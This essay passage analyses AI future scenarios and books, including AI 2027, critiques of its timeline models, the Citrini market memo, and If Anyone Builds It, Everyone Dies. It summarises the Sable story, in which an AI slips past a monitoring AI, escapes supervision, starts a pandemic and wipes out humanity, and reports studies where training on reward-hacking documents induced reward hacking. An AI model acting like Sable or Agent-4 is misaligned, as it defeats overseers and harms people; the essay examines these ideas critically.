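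### Several futures, or one

A story with a single timeline concentrates attention on one future. To spread attention across several, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *The future of AI*, which contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The stated purpose is to let policymakers test a policy against all of them.

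The Centre for Future Generations used almost the reverse of Kokotajlo's method. It listed 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and cut them to nine, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether countries sign a safety agreement. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible combinations. The staff discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and only then wrote stories, with advice from outside experts.

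Like *AI 2027*, the stories use dates and invented companies. In "Plateau", progress stalls and a company called FrontierAI stakes everything on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, and people get cheap, useful AI and time to adapt to it. If it succeeds, rivals copy the breakthrough, a powerful model gets loose, and criminals use it to attack businesses and city governments. The outcome depends on whether the training run works, rather than on a vote as in *AI 2027*, so readers have less reason to ask what anyone should have decided.

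Someone who reads all ten endings is unlikely to mistake any one of them for a prediction. But the set is hard to prove wrong, because it allows for AI both stalling and taking off. It also isn't a representative sample of possible futures. The think tank left out the possibility that powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more to policymakers.

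Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped other people would add variety, so they offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios and suggested that writers could save work by branching off from AI 2027. They received about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most were weak. In one, life carries on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre. In another, a speech by the Pope leads to world government. The blogger Yitzi wrote a better response, in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay superintelligence into the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that this could happen.

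The effort required probably explains part of the silence, since few people can match half a year's work by a team of five. Kokotajlo also points out that people who never write down a forecast can't be embarrassed by it. He most wanted entries from optimists inside AI companies, because he thinks many people there expect something like *AI 2027* and are too busy building it to write. The optimistic essays he had seen from company leaders didn't explain how anyone would make the AI safe or who would control it. With some irony, he called his own slowdown ending the most detailed existing positive vision of the future of AI.

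The team wrote the next alternative itself and published it in July 2026 as "AI 2040: Plan A". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommends an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

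## What a detailed scenario can and cannot show

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the probability of *AI 2027* happening exactly as written is "extremely small", because each added claim makes the whole scenario less likely. But added detail also helps readers picture the scenario, which can make it more convincing even though it is less probable.

### Detail and probability

Kokotajlo was applying the conjunction rule, under which two things can't both happen more often than either one does. People often break this rule without noticing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank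 teller, so the second answer can't be more likely. But 85% of the students chose it, because they judged by resemblance and Linda sounds like a feminist.

Professional forecasters did no better. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and people find an effect easier to believe when they can see its cause. Scenarios consist almost entirely of causes and effects, so they can seem more likely than they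 are.

Each uncertain step added to a story makes the whole story less likely. If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance regardless of the others, the chance of all eight happening is about 17%. Even at 95% a step, a story with twenty steps has only about a 36% chance. *AI 2027* has far more than twenty steps, and few readers would give any of them a 95% chance.

But there may be several ways to reach the same outcome. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance regardless of the others. The chance that none happens is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one is about 41%. A writer who describes one of these routes in detail is describing events that probably won't happen, even though they lead to an outcome that could well happen. Similarly, a detailed account of a car crash at a particular junction next Tuesday is almost certainly false, though there will be car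 crashes that day.

The 41% figure depends on the routes being independent, and routes to an AI takeover probably aren't. Suppose all five require a misaligned system, there is a 50% chance of such a system, and each route has an independent 20% chance if it exists. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to about 34%. If the five routes always succeed or fail together, it falls to 10%. Someone who doubts the shared premise therefore has a reason to doubt all the stories, however many there are. Readers also can't learn from the story whether 10% was the right figure.

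Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% made this mistake. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine 100 futures and ask how many include China stealing a model in February 2027, and then how many include people losing control of an AI system by any route.

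### Generalising from fictional evidence

The best-known warning about this use of stories is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that people began discussions of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films were historical cases. A writer chooses the events in a film, so they can't be treated like real events, whose causes may operate again. He thought a film could set the starting point of a discussion even for people who didn't believe it.

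To show why fiction makes a poor forecast, Yudkowsky wrote a sentence in which a hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword (30% probability), an iron crowbar (20%) or a mysterious black discus (45%). Nobody would want to read a novel written like this, so novelists choose one weapon and readers never see the others. Yudkowsky later included a takeover story, about an AI called Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The story is consistent with his warning if readers treat it as an illustration and look for the evidence elsewhere.

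*AI 2027* is a more honest guide to the future than *The Terminator*, because its authors tried to choose likely events and put some of their doubts in footnotes. But readers still see only one set of possible circumstances. The authors chose to put China two months behind OpenBrain when the committee meets, and this accounts for much of the pressure to keep using Agent-4. With a lead of two years, or a treaty, the same committee might have had an easy decision, so a reader who concludes that a real company could never risk slowing down is generalising from fictional evidence.

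A scenario can still show that a vague claim has at least one coherent version. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that people often talked about "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like, and that his team wanted to fill this gap. Someone who suspects that every takeover story depends on an implausible step can read *AI 2027* and look for that step. Wei Dai did this when he asked why Agent-4 would let people lock its shared memory, and the authors had to defend a specific event set in a particular month. A critic has much less detail to examine in a general warning that AI might get out of control.

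### The curve behind the date

Much of the criticism concerned the date. One of the research supplements to *AI 2027* used a computer model to forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder". In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) examined the model's code and the reasoning behind it in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

The model uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate falls below 80%. In the model's median case, this length starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and first doubles after 4.5 months. Its authors gave about 40% probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many such doublings take a total of 4.5 divided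 by 0.1, or 45 months, at which point the curve reaches tasks of infinite length.

This happens wherever the curve starts. A Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although its median moved to 2035. As titotal acknowledged, a curve that eventually breaks can still be a decent approximation for a while, and the model was meant to stop using this one past a certain threshold. But the authors still needed a good reason to prefer this curve to others, and titotal found their reasons weak.

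METR's data had only 11 points at the time, so many curves could fit it. titotal drew six, each with a plausible argument behind it, and got dates for superhuman coders that ranged from less than a year away to ten years away to never. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the past data about equally well, but one predicted that by 2030 AI would manage tasks of infinite length, while the other predicted tasks of a few months.

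The authors had also shared a graph, on their website and on social media, that no version of the model had produced. Lifland compared it with actual simulations and agreed that it wasn't representative. Titotal objected to anyone presenting "shoddy toy models" as rigorous research and attaching them to short stories, and most of all to people making life decisions on that basis.

Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He promised to correct the mistakes titotal had found and pay a $500 reward for them, but he maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He also said the forecast was "unfortunately" the best in the world and challenged others to do better. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the criticism but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

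On the curve itself, titotal seems to have the better argument. A forecast can be the best available and still be too weak to support a particular year. This means the 2027 guess, which may still have been a good one, rested mostly on the authors' judgement, while many readers probably thought it rested on the mathematics.

### The "postponed" scenario

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was less patient in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He had already called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and written that the future would very probably not go as described. That last point is true, but it is equally true of any scenario this detailed in which AI disappoints. He now added that Kokotajlo himself no longer expected human-level AI this decade, and that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled.

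But the authors had never been confident about 2027. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten on launch day that Kokotajlo's median for the start of the intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI, had already moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. A forecaster's most likely year can come before their median. Suppose someone gives 10% to 2026, 25% to 2027 and 20% to 2028, and spreads 45% over later years. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is 2028, because the total doesn't reach 50% until then. A reader who sees "2027" in the title probably won't know that it is the most likely year and not the median.

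Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back after the launch, as Marcus said, but in 2026 they brought them forward again. The table shows their median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

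| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

### How the predictions have done

The authors also compared their story with events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the things they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this estimate to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August.

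Some predictions were much more accurate than others. The story predicted that the best score on a test of programming skill would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The story also described advertisements for AI personal assistants that few people would use, and OpenAI released an agent that could book a trip but struggled to find users for it.

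The overall figure depends on how one combines the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories, but a simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75% instead of 65% in February. One result also depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress on METR's measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph, which contained an error.

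These grades cover the story's first few months, which are its most ordinary part. Someone who expected AI to improve steadily and stay under control could also have predicted poor personal assistants and rising revenue. These correct predictions should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of the chance that a system like Agent-4 will plot against its makers. They do count against the view that AI progress would stop in 2025.

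In November 2026, the authors returned their forecasts to 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. This means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

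Their main reason was METR's new estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The authors also warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

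The news supported the story's date but counted against the authors' modelling. Even under their most aggressive forecast in August, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. Titotal had argued that such forecasts were much more uncertain than the authors admitted, and underestimating the speed-up supports that argument as much as overestimating it would have. Readers should probably take the risk of very rapid progress in 2027 seriously without trusting anyone's forecast of the exact month.

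### Scenarios that change what they describe

A forecast about people may change what they do. Investors saw an example on Sunday 22 February 2026, when Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published a memo dated June 2028.

In the memo's scenario, as Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment has passed 10% and share prices have fallen 38%. Companies produce more and more, but people without wages can't buy the output, which the memo calls "ghost GDP". The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describes this as "a scenario, not a prediction".

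On February 23, 2026, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%, according to the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Some companies named in the memo fell much further. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, reports that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

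It is hard to say how large that part was, because investors were also worried about new tariffs. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) attributes IBM's 13% fall to new coding tools from Anthropic, and only American Express's 7% fall to research about job losses. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, thought his essay had brought existing worries to a head. According to Oninvest, he said he wouldn't have made it free if he had known it would move share prices.

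The fall also doesn't show that investors found the memo's economics convincing. Lichtenberg quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked where all the AI revenue would come from if nobody could afford to buy anything. A second article by Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities issued a rebuttal within days. An investor who thought the memo was nonsense could still have had a good reason to sell on Monday morning if she expected other people to believe it.

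The memo did little to bring about the future it described. Lower share prices don't make AI systems more able to replace people, and the fall in prices was small. Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10% fall, sustained through the second quarter, would reduce American growth in 2026 by about half a percentage point. Monday's fall was a tenth of that size, and the market was down less than 2% over the month.

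Kokotajlo and his colleagues want *AI 2027* to help prevent the future it describes. Marcus thinks it may instead help bring that future about, because stories about imminent superintelligence are "practically marketing materials" for companies that need to raise money. Kokotajlo takes this concern seriously, but says that people in a bus heading for a cliff shouldn't keep quiet for fear that the driver will accelerate. His reply seems right if AI companies can also hear the rest of the public.

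It is hard to tell a successful warning from a wrong forecast. If governments slow AI development in 2027 and no superintelligence appears, critics will say the scenario was wrong, and supporters will say people listened. The November forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows development. That condition is reasonable, but it would not settle this argument.

### When AI systems read the stories

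Many stories about AI turning against humanity also end up in language models' training data, because that data includes enormous amounts of text from the internet. Some researchers worry that a model learns from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave. Kokotajlo's interviewer suggested this might explain Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that alarmed its users, though this is only a guess.

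Two experiments suggest that the effect is real. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic had a language model write two sets of documents. One set said that Anthropic's model, Claude, often cheats to get a high score, and the other said that it doesn't. The documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it. Models trained on the first set became more inclined to cheat. Further training of the kind companies use to make a model helpful and harmless eliminated the worst cheating.

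In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse in tests, while adding documents about AI behaving well reduced the misaligned share of their answers from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

The models in the second experiment had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, about a sixtieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the largest systems. The researchers also added documents in bulk, so their results are weak evidence of what a single scenario does among trillions of words. The fall to 9% is probably the most useful result for writers, because it suggests that companies could counteract frightening stories by adding better ones to the training data, without asking anyone to stop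 writing about the danger.

Kokotajlo isn't much troubled by this effect. He compares an AI system that would take over because it had read *AI 2027* to a rocket with raccoons in the machinery. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but the astronauts still shouldn't get on, because a team that let raccoons in has probably missed other things. This is a good reason not to trust such a system, but companies may use it anyway. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a committee sees evidence of sabotage and votes 6–4 to carry on.

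## The popular book as a public campaign

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out from the commercial publisher Little, Brown on 16 September 2025, five months after the free website *AI 2027*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted the book to reach readers who had never heard of them. Until about 2022, MIRI had mostly done technical research on how to build superintelligence safely. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy, "death with dignity", because he thought humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the problem. This was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but MIRI did largely switch from research to raising the alarm.

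In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander says he would happily recommend the book to ordinary people as an introduction to its subject. He also judges it as publicity, on the view that a book is "a ritual object used to power a media blitz" that fixes a paragraph or so in the public's mind. Most of the people a blitz reaches never open the book, so it could succeed as publicity even if few people followed its argument.

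### A case, a story and a remedy

The first part of the book argues that companies can't choose what a trained system will want, and that a superintelligence with the wrong wants would defeat us. This part includes the game of gods and the chatbot Mink. The second part tells how one AI, Sable, wipes out humanity. The third proposes a treaty under which the leading countries ban further AI progress. An agency would inspect any large collection of AI chips, and people without a licence could own only a few. Governments would also ban research that lets developers train AI with fewer chips, since such training is easier to hide. As a last resort, they would bomb a rogue state's data centres, even if it threatened nuclear war in return.

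A reader who skipped from the first part to the third would have to accept bombing raids based only on an abstract argument. The story in between shows her what the treaty is supposed to prevent. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story ties the first part's arguments together and that some people find the danger more real once they imagine a particular path to disaster. They call the story an illustration and say their case rests on the first part. But a reader who finds the story silly may still feel that she has refuted the argument.

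The book is about 60,000 words long and takes roughly four hours to read. The authors tested drafts mainly on people who knew nothing about the subject, and they moved many of their replies to informed critics to an online supplement that readers open with QR codes. This makes the book quick for newcomers to read but frustrating for sceptics, whose objections it may not address. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, says that the book's title promises evidence but that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a fictional story.

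### The story of Sable

An AI company called Galvanic builds Sable, an AI that becomes much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. Nobody at Galvanic knows exactly how this works. The company decides to run Sable on all its chips for 16 hours and give it some hard maths problems. As a precaution, it tells Sable not to improve itself and sets a smaller AI to watch Sable's thoughts. But Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the smaller AI doesn't recognise, and concludes that it should improve itself and escape supervision. It passes this aim on to the weaker version that Galvanic releases to the public.

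Copies of the public version find one another and collect money, computers and human helpers, some of whom believe that Sable is their boyfriend. Sable still needs people to keep the power on, so it doesn't kill them yet. It also puts off making itself much smarter, because it can't be sure that a smarter successor would want what it wants, the same problem Galvanic had with Sable. Instead it starts a pandemic that people can keep in check only with the help of AI. Frightened people keep giving Sable more computing power and letting AI do more of their work. Eventually Sable works out how to make itself smarter without changing what it wants, becomes superintelligent and no longer needs anyone. Humanity dies, perhaps only as a side effect of the heat from Sable's factories.

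*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* portrays Galvanic as fairly careful, and its website explains in one line that this was "to provide a challenge to Sable". Galvanic's caution also supports the word "anyone" in the title. If Galvanic had been reckless, readers could have concluded that a more responsible company would be safe.

### Too many twists

Alexander liked the book but not this story. He mainly objects to the technique that makes Sable smarter when it runs on more chips. As far as he knows, nothing like it exists, and it lets one AI become dangerous in a single night, when the process might have taken years and involved several competing AIs. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, it is their central disagreement with more moderate people and they should have argued for it. If they don't, they seem to have rigged the story. A reader can say "I dunno,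 sounds kind of crazy" at each twist in the rest of the story, which is a series of hacks, secret copies and AI boyfriends.

Alexander prefers plots in which "everything sounds eerily normal given the technologies involved", and compares the ideal to *The Martian* rather than *Star Wars*. His example is *AI 2027*, which he praises as boring because people in it hand the economy to an AI for ordinary commercial reasons. He worked on *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but he plausibly explains why Yudkowsky and Soares's story is different. For years, they had to answer critics who said that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet. Sable, the AI in their story, therefore has to use cunning to get what companies now routinely give their AI systems.

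*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the authors chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have let the authors skip most of the plot. They consider that entirely plausible, but thought readers wouldn't. They describe the plot they chose as "more plausible, and thus less realistic", since real events don't have to be believable. In 2025, the company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a pornographic anime companion and won a defence contract at about the time that Grok was calling itself Hitler. The authors doubt that anyone would have accepted this in a story about Sable.

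The authors and Alexander both wanted a plot that readers would find plausible, but they disagreed about what that was. Alexander seems right, and the best evidence is the authors' own list of three other ways the story could have begun. In one, there is never a breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy, people patch each fault as it appears, and on an ordinary Tuesday the systems become capable of cutting humanity out. If that version ends the same way, as the authors believe, they could have told it and avoided the objection. It would have been harder to write, because a danger that builds up everywhere over many years has no obvious first scene, whereas a 16-hour experiment gives the reader a place, a deadline and one machine to watch.

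AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how the makers of a 40-minute video adapted the plot, cutting some parts for simplicity and changing others to bring Sable closer to current AI systems. This suggests they shared some of Alexander's worry. Still, nobody has measured how many readers Sable's twists put off. The satellite stories from the As-If Machine drew more complaints about plausibility than the science stories but also changed attitudes more, so the twists may do less harm than he thinks.

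Yudkowsky and Soares also knew that one story couldn't establish their claim that nearly every path leads to extinction. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that a longer book would have explored several scenarios, and elsewhere that ten or a hundred would have been more convincing. They invite unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story in which things go well, though few readers of a popular book will do so. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

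### Selling the book before anyone could read it

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarizes the book. "Anyone" means that no builder would be safe, and "everyone" means that the winner of the race would die too, which is the main reason for governments and companies to sign a treaty. Someone who sees only the cover learns the conclusion but none of the reasons for it, and may suspect that the authors are cranks.

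Endorsements were meant to deal with that suspicion. Stephen Fry wrote that he wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader until they had read the book. Former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and several former national security officials also endorsed it. Bernanke had no connection with the field, but he received an advance copy through the family of a well-known economist whose son had grown up with one of the book's supporters.

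Some of the endorsers did not accept the claim in the book's title. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre, writes in a blurb on Yudkowsky and Soares's website that he is sceptical that AI is on course to cause human extinction, but allows that this may be a failure of his imagination. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the book "sober", although he had written in 2023 that he didn't think AI posed a risk of extinction. The campaign also chose whom to ask and which answers to print, so the list of names is weak evidence that the argument is correct. It is better evidence that public figures could be associated with the subject without embarrassment, which MIRI considered a large part of the task.

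In May 2025, Soares asked sympathisers in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* to order early. He explained that shops count advance orders as sales in the week of publication, and that first-week sales decide whether a book makes the bestseller list, which affects how many people read it. Orders placed before the first printing in mid-June would help even more, because they influence how many copies the publisher prints, how many copies shops stock and how prominently shops display them. His publishers had told him that 10,000 advance orders would give the book a good chance of making the list and that 20,000 "would be a big deal".

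Soares also offered to coordinate the timing of posts by people with large followings. Buyers who sent proof of a preorder could join two online events, one of them a conversation with the blogger Tim Urban. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed the appeal on to his blog's readers, and *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* told effective altruists that the book explained the risk better than any earlier book.

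### Seventh on the list

The campaign succeeded in getting the book onto the *New York Times* bestseller lists dated 5 October 2025, where it was seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. The lists rank books against one another without giving the number of copies sold, so the same sales might put a book higher in a quiet week and leave it off the lists in a busy one.

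The ranking also covers a single week, and advance orders concentrate months of demand in it. If 7,000 people order a book between May and September and another 3,000 buy it in its first week on sale, it enters the list with 10,000 sales. A book that sells 4,000 copies a week for ten weeks reaches four times as many buyers but never sells as many in one week. People who order a book four months early at the author's request also mostly agree with the author already. Seventh place therefore partly reflects how well organised Yudkowsky and Soares's existing supporters were.

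MIRI (2025) reported the book's list position in its account of the campaign, but not the number of copies sold. It said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than any income it brought in. According to a forum commenter, the book had about 5,000 advance orders at the time of one of the authors' pre-publication question-and-answer events. Before the launch, Alexander spoke of exposing tens of thousands of people to the argument. Even 50,000 copies would be about one for every 5,000 American adults, and some buyers never finish a book or even start it.

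A place on the bestseller list helps publicize a book. The publisher's description of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares now begins "INSTANT NEW YORK TIMES BESTSELLER", and presumably will for as long as the book is in print. A new book also gives broadcasters a reason to interview its authors now. Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, Sam Harris's podcast and the political programme *Breaking Points*, and talked to the YouTube educator Hank Green. MIRI says these appearances drew millions of views. If so, most people who encountered the argument heard one of the authors explain it and did not read the book.

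### Chore or thriller

Three weeks before the book went on sale, Stephen Marche reviewed it for the *New York Times* together with *The AI Con*, which attacks the claims of AI companies. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares's book "reads like a Scientology manual" full of "weird, unhelpful parables", and compared reading it to being locked in a room with annoying students on magic mushrooms. David Shariatmadari of the *Guardian* found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cared about the future should read its arguments.

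These verdicts conflict over whether the book explains itself well, which ought to be easy to judge. Other reviewers were similarly divided. Tom Whipple of *The Times* said it sometimes read like a thriller, while Transformer, which agreed that the book should be a wake-up call, found it "such a chore to read". One reviewer in the *Spectator* called the book important, and another, in *The end is nigh*, called it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", poor technical analysis and even worse geopolitics.

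Reviewers who already know the debate are poorly placed to say how newcomers will react. In *More Was Possible*, Collier wrote that she found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, but that it was meant for "the sane and happy majority" who had read none of that, and she couldn't guess whether it would convince them. Parables may be the only part that a newcomer can repeat to a friend, even if they bore readers who already know them.

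The reviewers who accepted the argument questioned what could be done about it. Whipple found the book's claims credible and hoped they were wrong, because he could see no way to avoid the outcome, although a third of the book is about how to avoid it. Grace Byron, whose *Washington Post* review also ran in the *Las Vegas Review-Journal*, considered the book a polemic with vague instructions. The instructions for governments are quite specific, however, and Alexander thought they were too specific. He compared them to socialists' discussions of which jobs they will have after the revolution. He had little doubt that the major powers could police a ban once they had agreed on one, but he wanted to know how anyone would get them to agree. The book's answer is that officials should signal that they are open to a treaty and everyone else should talk, protest and vote.

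The passage about bombing data centres didn't help the campaign. Alexander would have reduced it to a sentence about following standard arms control practice, and predicted that hostile critics would seize on the passage. The *Spectator*'s hostile reviewer did, writing that the plan had a good chance of starting a nuclear war. Leaving the threat out would have been better publicity but less honest, since an unenforced treaty would not prevent the danger the book describes.

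### What the campaign changed

MIRI says that conversations with policymakers became more productive in 2025 and that several unnamed members of Congress told it the book had affected their thinking. The members may have said this out of politeness, as politicians often do with authors, and MIRI said it was too early to assess the impact with confidence. Public concern about AI, as measured by Pew, hardly changed between 2023 and mid-2026.

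Donations are a more concrete measure, though an ambiguous one. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people gave $1.8 million in MIRI's first fundraiser for six years, and a matching grant added $1.6 million. The target was $6 million. The 195 new donors gave 38% of the money. Even if the book brought in all of them, that is few people after millions of views. MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. MIRI doesn't credit the book with any of these gifts. If the book did help persuade Moskovitz, its most valuable effect came through one reader, and neither sales nor polls would detect it.

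In the autumn of 2026, MIRI announced that the global conversation on AI had begun. MIRI mentioned a resignation from Anthropic, calls by AI executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and incidents involving rogue AI systems, but not its own bestseller. The book may have prepared some people to interpret those events, but nobody can tell how the conversation would have gone without it. MIRI has continued to distribute the book, and offered 1,000 free e-books that people could keep or send to someone else.

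### Bostrom's and Tegmark's books

Yudkowsky and Soares had less to introduce to readers than Bostrom did in 2014. *Superintelligence* came from a university press, and apart from the fable of the sparrows, it mostly sets out careful classifications, with chapters on the routes to superintelligence and the ways of controlling it. It reached the public largely through a few famous readers. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Many more people must have seen that remark than read the book.

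The physicist Max Tegmark wrote *Life 3.0* (2017) for a wider audience and opened it with a story. The Omega Team, a small group inside a technology company, secretly builds Prometheus, an AI that is good at designing better AI. The team uses it first for online odd jobs, then for animated films, new products and news channels. Each step is a sensible business decision, and the profits pay for the next. The Omegas use their wealth and media to help politicians they like, and end up running the world. This route to power is less dramatic than Sable's and probably closer to what Alexander wants.

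In Tegmark's opening tale, Prometheus stays locked up and does as it is told. The tale raises the question of whether a handful of unelected people should have such a machine, even if they mean well. Tegmark only later considers how Prometheus might break out. The Sable story does not raise the question of who should rule with a superintelligence, because nobody in that book is able to rule with one.

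### Companies as the villains

Several rival books focus on people again. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports on OpenAI and compares the AI industry to colonial empires that took other people's land and labour. Her characters include executives fighting over the company, Kenyans it paid poorly to read violent text, and Chileans who didn't want a data centre to use their water. Australian Book Review retells one of her scenes, in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, worries that someone might cut off his hand and put it on a palm scanner to get at the company's secrets.

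*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, barely treats the machines as characters. It argues that "AI" is a sales term for a mix of different kinds of automation, and that promises of utopia and warnings of doom both make the products seem more powerful than they are. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), the historian Jill Lepore traces the urge to turn citizens into data back to punch cards and demographic profiles. In Finn's summary of her argument, governments and companies now share a digital system that automates public debate and may end up controlling it. He concludes from the book that this system is the result of human choices and is more fragile than it looks.

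| Book | Who drives events | What threatens people | What readers see clearly | What they may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Sable | A machine with its own aims | Why a careful company could fail | Who profits now, and who is already getting hurt |
| *Life 3.0* (opening tale) | The Omega Team | A few people with an obedient machine | How ordinary business could lead to total power | That the machine might not obey |
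| *Empire of AI* | OpenAI's leaders | Ambition and secrecy | Real decisions, and the workers who pay for them | Dangers that better leaders wouldn't remove |
| *The AI Con* | Companies and their marketers | Hype that employers and officials believe | Bad products and the interests behind them | Dangers from products that work |
| *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* | Governments and companies over many decades | Automated control of public debate | That AI has a history and people could have chosen otherwise | What is new about systems that act on their own |

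OpenAI, the company in Hao's book, is an easier villain than Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's. A company has former employees who will talk and laws it might have broken, and readers already know from tobacco and oil what can be done about one. Hao's readers can support a union or a lawsuit, while Yudkowsky and Soares's readers need the United States and China to sign a treaty. But if the trouble with OpenAI is its leaders, then better leaders should be enough to fix it, and the first part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that they would not be.

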